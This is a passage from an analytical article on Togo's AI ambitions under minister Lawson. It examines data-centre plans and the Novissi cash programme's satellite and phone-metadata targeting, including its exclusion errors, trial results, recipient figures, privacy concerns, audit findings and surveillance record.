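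Togo's government signed a memorandum of understanding with Huawei, another large partner, on 16 October 2026, while Gnassingbé was visiting the Chinese company's headquarters in Shenzhen. According to allAfrica, the agreement covers connectivity, energy, transport, "smart" customs and technology transfer, among other subjects. Neither that report nor the November article mentions an AI cluster or a price. The agreement extends cooperation from 2024 beyond telecoms. This breadth is the risk, because a government that relied on one company's equipment for its networks, power and customs would have little bargaining power when it negotiated repairs or upgrades.

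Local skills are a partial answer, because they remain when a partner leaves. République Togolaise's *Lomé débat de souveraineté numérique à l'ère de l'IA* reports that Emmanuel Vitus Agbenowossi, who heads the Togolese chapter of the Internet Society, defined digital sovereignty as the national capacity to develop such skills. Togo AI Lab fits that definition fairly well. It hired several of the best entrants from a 2024 Zindi contest on demand for fibre-optic networks. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to Germany, Luxembourg and Belgium with the German aid agency GIZ, according to TechReviewAfrica's *Togo AI Lab studies European best practices* (2026). Its stops included MeluXina, a Luxembourg supercomputer that the European Union helped to fund, which makes it a working example of the joint financing Lawson wants.

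Electricity is a harder limit. A data centre needs power day and night, but almost half the people in the region have no electricity. Backup generators usually burn diesel, and Togo imports its oil. The war in the Middle East is expected to raise oil prices by about 32% this year, and the government has already added 20 billion francs to its fuel subsidies.

The $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which had yet to get under way in July 2026, could pay for 240 centres at Ghana's price. The shortage Lawson describes is real. Munga puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity below 1% and says that only 5% of its AI talent can get the compute they need. But a country short of compute does not necessarily need to build a data centre, because its researchers can also rent chips by the hour or download and adapt open models.

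Research on translating African languages supports Voix du Togo, the cheaper option, more than it supports a regional cluster. *The African Languages Lab* (2026) reports on fairly small models that were trained on data in particular languages and tested in 31. They scored an average of 15 points higher than models without this training on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. One model with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, matched or beat Google Translate in several languages, including Yoruba and Twi. The paper concludes that the main bottleneck was data, not model size. The result may not carry over to Togo's smallest languages, because Yoruba and Twi have millions of speakers, and it concerns translation, not speech.

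Renting is less suitable for confidential data. George said that analysts in Ghanaian ministers' offices had entered classified material into ChatGPT and Claude, and he called this a critical national risk. A local data centre helps only if it gives those analysts a tool as useful as those chatbots. A small government server running an open model might be enough for much of their work. Togo could train its language models on rented chips, since it plans to make them open, and keep health and court records on a secure server at home. A regional cluster would make more sense once the newly digitised ministries have enough work to use its capacity.

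## The benefits she cites, the risks and the test of Novissi

Novissi is Lawson's main evidence that an African government can use AI for its own purposes. Togo launched the programme on 8 April 2020, after lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The name means "solidarity" in Ewe. To avoid in-person contact, people registered and received their money by mobile phone, and a basic phone was enough.

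At Davos in January 2025, Lawson described a two-step method, according to Tih. The government used satellite images to find the poorest places and phone metadata (records of when, where and how people use their phones) to find the poorest individuals. It then invited those people by text message to register with their voter numbers.

Only the later, rural part of Novissi worked this way. In the first months, the government paid informal workers in and around Lomé, such as hairdressers, taxi drivers and tailors, whom it identified by the occupations listed in the voter register. That approach doesn't necessarily reach the poorest people. The government had no list of poor households in the countryside, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. Researchers, mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, and Northwestern University, designed the AI method for the rural expansion,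 which the charity GiveDirectly funded.

### How the method worked

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the steps:

1. A model estimated the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo from satellite images. The researchers averaged the squares within each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the government chose the poorest 100.
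2. In September 2020, Togo's statistics institute surveyed phone users in those cantons and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers used twelve facts about each household to estimate how much its members consumed per day.
3. With the respondents' consent, the researchers matched the answers to metadata from Togo's two phone operators. They calculated hundreds of measures for each person, including how many people they called, which phone masts they used and how much data they bought. A second model learned which patterns went with poverty.
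4. That model then estimated the daily consumption of every phone subscriber, surveyed or not. The programme had enough money for the poorest 29% of people in the chosen cantons, which meant those on less than about $1.25 a day.

Lawson's 2024 article mentions the phone survey, but Tih's report of the Davos panel does not. The survey is essential because without it the model has no examples of who is poor. Lawson also told the panel that Togo had "a map of all the revenues earned by the Togolese". This overstates what the satellite model can do, since it ranks places by relative wealth and does not measure anyone's income. Its estimates for cantons had a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in a household survey, where 1 would be a perfect match.

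### How many of the poorest it missed

Aiken and colleagues tested the phone model against other ways of choosing recipients. They simulated payments to 29% of the people in a survey and counted how many of the poorest 29% each method left out, a measure they call the exclusion error. They ran the test for the rural programme and for a hypothetical national one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, national simulation |
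|---|---|---|
| Phone metadata and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal occupations, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Full household registry with a well-calibrated poverty score | Not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model was the best available option for the rural programme, but in this test it still missed 53% of the people it was meant to find, the poorest 29%. The same share of recipients were not in that group. Many of these recipients were still poor, since more than half of all Togolese live below the international poverty line.

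According to the paper's summary, the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing recipients by where they lived. The reduction was 21% in the rural programme but only 4% in the national simulation, where paying all farm workers would have worked slightly better than the phone model. The phone model made 9–35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a full registry of households, which Togo had no time to build in a pandemic.

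Lawson said at Davos that World Bank money was helping to scale the method up and that officials who had distrusted it, whom she called "the legacy people", now accepted it. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, the platform is now central to a $29 million World Bank project for a permanent safety net. J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials, and some of its members designed the method. But Aiken and colleagues found that using a model or phone data about 18 months out of date erased nearly all the accuracy the method had gained over choosing recipients by where they lived. A permanent programme would need regular new surveys, and with more time and money the government could also build the registry that does better.

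The method has spread, which supports Lawson's view that others can learn from Togo. J-PAL reports that GiveDirectly adapted it for Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In a 2025 pilot in the Malawian city of Mzuzu, digital targeting cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half and operating costs by 40%.

### What the cash did

Dean Karlan, a Northwestern economist who worked on Novissi, presented research on it at a J-PAL session in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, two days before Lawson's panel. The findings reported in News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit features Session on AI in Governance* (2026) match those of a randomised trial that Aiken, Bellue and colleagues had already described in a working paper, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023).

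The trial covered 49,083 people who had registered for the rural programme by January 2021 and whom the phone model had classed as poor enough to qualify. A random 27,673 of them immediately began receiving five monthly payments of 8,620 CFA francs ($15.50) for women and 7,450 ($13) for men. The other 21,410, who were not told in advance that they would be paid, received the same total from June 2021. In May, before the second group was paid, interviewers called 24,294 people from both groups. About 42% responded, and 9,511 interviews were usable.

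The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which compare a change with how much people normally differ. Mental health improved by 0.07 standard deviations, and food security and an index of overall welfare each improved by 0.06. People's view of their own economic status rose by 0.04, though the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.074). A gain of 0.07 would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about three places. These effects are small, but so were the payments, and other trials of cash aid during the pandemic found effects of similar size. The researchers found no clear effect on financial health, access to health care or how much people worked.

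News On AIR reported that these gains appeared when "AI-supported targeting was applied". This is misleading because the phone model had selected everyone in the trial, including the people who had to wait. The trial therefore measured the effect of the cash and can't show whether AI chose better recipients than another method would have.

The trial did test whether machine learning could estimate the programme's effects from phone metadata instead of interviews, and the result was mostly negative. The models explained less than 5% of the differences between people in food security, mental health and the other welfare measures, and most of the estimated effects were close to zero. The researchers could tell roughly from phone records who had been poor for a long time, but very little about who was short of food that month. This is a serious weakness in an emergency tool, since droughts, floods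 and lockdowns can hit people who were not poor before.

### Recipients and money

Published totals for Novissi differ widely. In her 2024 article, Lawson wrote that more than 920,000 informal workers had enrolled and that the AI-assisted part had supported more than 150,000 households. J-PAL counts about 1.6 million people registered, 820,000 paid and $32 million distributed. NK gives 566,567 recipients and 11.3 billion francs, but only for the first phase.

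The trial paper by Aiken and colleagues lists the recipients of each part separately, so most of these figures can be reconciled. The first dollar amount below converts NK's total at about 556 francs to the dollar. The others are estimates based on the size and number of payments.

| Part of Novissi | Main basis for choosing people | Recipients | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban areas, from April 2020 | Occupation | 567,002 | $20 million |
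| Soudou canton, August 2020 | Place | 5,850 | $0.3 million |
| Savanes region, February 2021 | Place | 244,302 | $2.2 million |
| Rural programme, November 2020 to August 2021 | Place and phone metadata | 138,589 | $9.7 million |
| Total | | 955,743 | $32 million |

Some people in Savanes, Togo's northernmost region, probably received both the one-off payment there and the rural payments. About 70% of the rural recipients lived in the region, so Novissi paid between 860,000 and 956,000 different people. Lawson's figure of 920,000 fits that range and is probably the number of people paid, not the number who registered. J-PAL's figure of 820,000 looks too low. It is almost exactly the total without the rural programme, although the $32 million seems to include that programme.

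Lawson's figure of "150,000 households" is also imprecise, because the programme paid individuals, and its rural part paid 138,589 of them. The $4 million often cited for the rural programme covers only its first stage, planned for about 57,000 people.

Phone metadata therefore helped to choose about one Novissi recipient in seven. When Lawson introduced Novissi in New Delhi, she said Togo "used two AI algorithms" for it, and a listener could easily have concluded that AI chose every recipient. Mobile money and an up-to-date voter register accounted for most of what the programme achieved in its first months, when speed mattered most.

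### Schools, clinics, public services and jobs

Lawson expects AI to bring the greatest benefits in government, health, education and farming. In her 2024 article, she looks forward to software that predicts outbreaks of preventable disease and to AI tutors that take over administrative tasks so that teachers can teach. In February 2026, she told the New Delhi panel that she imagined a tutor for every schoolchild, able to explain maths and science in the child's own language. Such a tutor would take over some of the teaching, a larger role than she described in 2024, and she did not cite any trial of one.

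Lawson will consider the next five years a success if every Togolese is "one phone call away" from any public service. She said digital transformation had so far meant moving from paper to screen, but people could talk to an AI system. This would help those who can't read, if they had a phone and the system understood their language.

Besides Novissi, the only use of AI she described in both Lillestrøm and New Delhi was planning fibre-optic networks, and she gave no figures for what it had saved. She told the New Delhi panel that AI's impact was close to nine out of ten whenever Africans applied it to their own problems, but she did not explain the scale. Novissi might rate a nine for speed, but it would rate lower for accuracy.

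At the World Bank's Seoul summit on AI and jobs, Lawson presented a national AI training programme that combines coding, English and digital skills, allAfrica reported. The sponsored article on allAfrica describes such courses as preparation for the jobs of the future and names the coding school École 42 as a partner. Neither account includes figures for how many people have completed the training or found work afterwards. The organisers argued that AI can provide jobs for young people, but no published quotation shows Lawson making that argument.

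### The risks she names and those she leaves out

In Lillestrøm and New Delhi, Lawson mostly warned that Africans might be left with no AI or with AI that doesn't suit them. Besides the shortages of infrastructure, data and local-language tools, she said that fewer and fewer African children were choosing maths and science. She also feared that the Global South would remain only a consumer of the technology.

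The one exception was trust. Nizar Patria of Indonesia told the New Delhi panel that AI must be transparent and accountable and that deepfakes must not deceive people. Lawson agreed that trust was very important and added that half of Africans are under 18. She did not say what would make an AI system trustworthy.

Lawson does not discuss privacy, state surveillance, job losses, biased decisions or the loss of human control over advanced AI in either transcript. In Lillestrøm, Jacobs spoke of bias against Black and Brown people, and Sharma spoke of technology that shifts power from citizens to the state.

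Some of the gaps have fair explanations. Verdier had asked about barriers to using AI, not about its dangers, and at the Lomé forum Lawson did say that Africa should protect its data. In Lillestrøm, Lamanauskas also described an "optimism divide", with about 70% of people in the Global South expecting AI to help them, while many people in rich countries feared for their jobs. A minister trying to win investment has little reason to dwell on the dangers. But Lawson had an obvious occasion to discuss them in her own best example, Novissi, which raises questions about privacy and unfair exclusion.

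### People without phones

A programme that pays people by phone excludes those without access to one. In the 2018–19 household survey, half of rural Togolese owned a phone, but only 33% of rural women did, compared with 71% of rural men. Ownership had probably risen by the time the rural programme began. People could also put their own SIM card into a borrowed phone, and GiveDirectly sent small field teams to encourage registration.

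Even so, Aiken and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The researchers found that the model did not systematically disadvantage women or any ethnic group. However, they tested this on households whose phone numbers they could match to call records, so the result does not cover women who had no phone.

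The International Budget Partnership's *Togo's gender-sensitive cash transfer program* praises Novissi for paying women more than men. This helped women who registered, but the many rural women without a phone had a harder time getting any money.

Lawson said at Davos that citizens were pleased "because they received cash". That is probably true of the people who were paid, but she offered no evidence about those the programme turned down or never reached.

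### Consent and control of the data

The researchers asked the people they surveyed for consent, but they do not report asking the millions of other subscribers whose consumption the model estimated. Asking everyone would have been slow, and in an emergency the government could argue that the benefit to poor people justified using the records without permission. That argument is weaker for a permanent programme, because the government would have time to ask people or at least let them opt out.

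Phone metadata contains no conversations but is still sensitive. The records showed who contacted whom, when, and through which mast, and so roughly where people lived and travelled. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes before analysing the data, but they acknowledge that some people can often still be identified and that "bad actors" could misuse such data. Inviting the poorest subscribers by text also required linking the scores back to real phone numbers.

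Novissi also fell short of the digital sovereignty Lawson calls for. The researchers kept the data on secure university servers, under a plan that a Berkeley ethics committee had approved, so an American university controlled access to a very detailed record of Togolese life. This may have protected people from misuse of the data by their own government. Lawson told the New Delhi audience that Togo had depended on its partnership with Berkeley during the pandemic and had wanted its own capacity afterwards, which is why her ministry now has a data science team.

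### The audit of the Covid-19 fund

Togo's Court of Auditors released an 86-page report on the country's Covid-19 fund in late January 2023. It found "significant irregularities", according to Africanews' *Togo in uproar* (2023). Global Voices' *Reports on COVID fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023) quotes the politician Nathaniel Olympio, who put the fund at 183.5 billion francs and the spending affected by irregularities at 39.4 billion. Africanews mentions a total of 108 billion, possibly because it counts something different.

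If Olympio's figure is right, the irregularities affected more than three times the 11.3 billion francs that Novissi paid out in its first phase, so most of the disputed money cannot have been the programme's.

The details about Novissi come from NK's article, which is openly hostile to the government. It lists findings that the ministry transferred money to the two phone operators in a way that broke a decree, did not follow the decree's accounting procedure, made payments without a legal basis and failed to apply the decree's article 13. NK adds that the court wrote to Lawson about the irregularities and got no response.

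These are failures of procedure and accounting. NK does not report any finding that recipients went unpaid or that anyone stole money. The dates may explain part of the problem. The decree is from 2 July 2020, and NK says the first phase ended on 9 June. If that is right, the ministry paid out billions of francs before the rules for doing so existed. That is understandable in the first weeks of a pandemic, but it doesn't excuse leaving the auditors' letters unanswered.

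The government replied that the court had not established any embezzlement or fraud, and that extreme urgency could explain why some spending was ineligible, according to Africanews' *Togo's Covid-19 fund scandal* (2023). Lawson later defended herself before the National Assembly. NK says she convinced few people but does not report what she said.

### Surveillance and internet shutdowns

How much Togolese can trust their government with phone data also depends on its record. In September 2017, when Lawson was the minister responsible for telecoms, the authorities cut off the internet during anti-government protests. The ECOWAS court ruled in June 2020 that the shutdown had violated the right to freedom of expression.

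Two months later the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that attackers had used Pegasus, spyware sold to governments, against a Togolese bishop, a priest and two opposition figures in 2019. Pegasus can read messages and switch on a phone's microphone, so using it is far more intrusive than collecting metadata.

Both events happened before Novissi began, so neither involved its data. But call and location records that help a ministry find poor people could also help a security service find out who attended a protest and whom they called afterwards. In Lillestrøm and New Delhi, Lawson did not say which rules would stop another part of the government from using the records this way.
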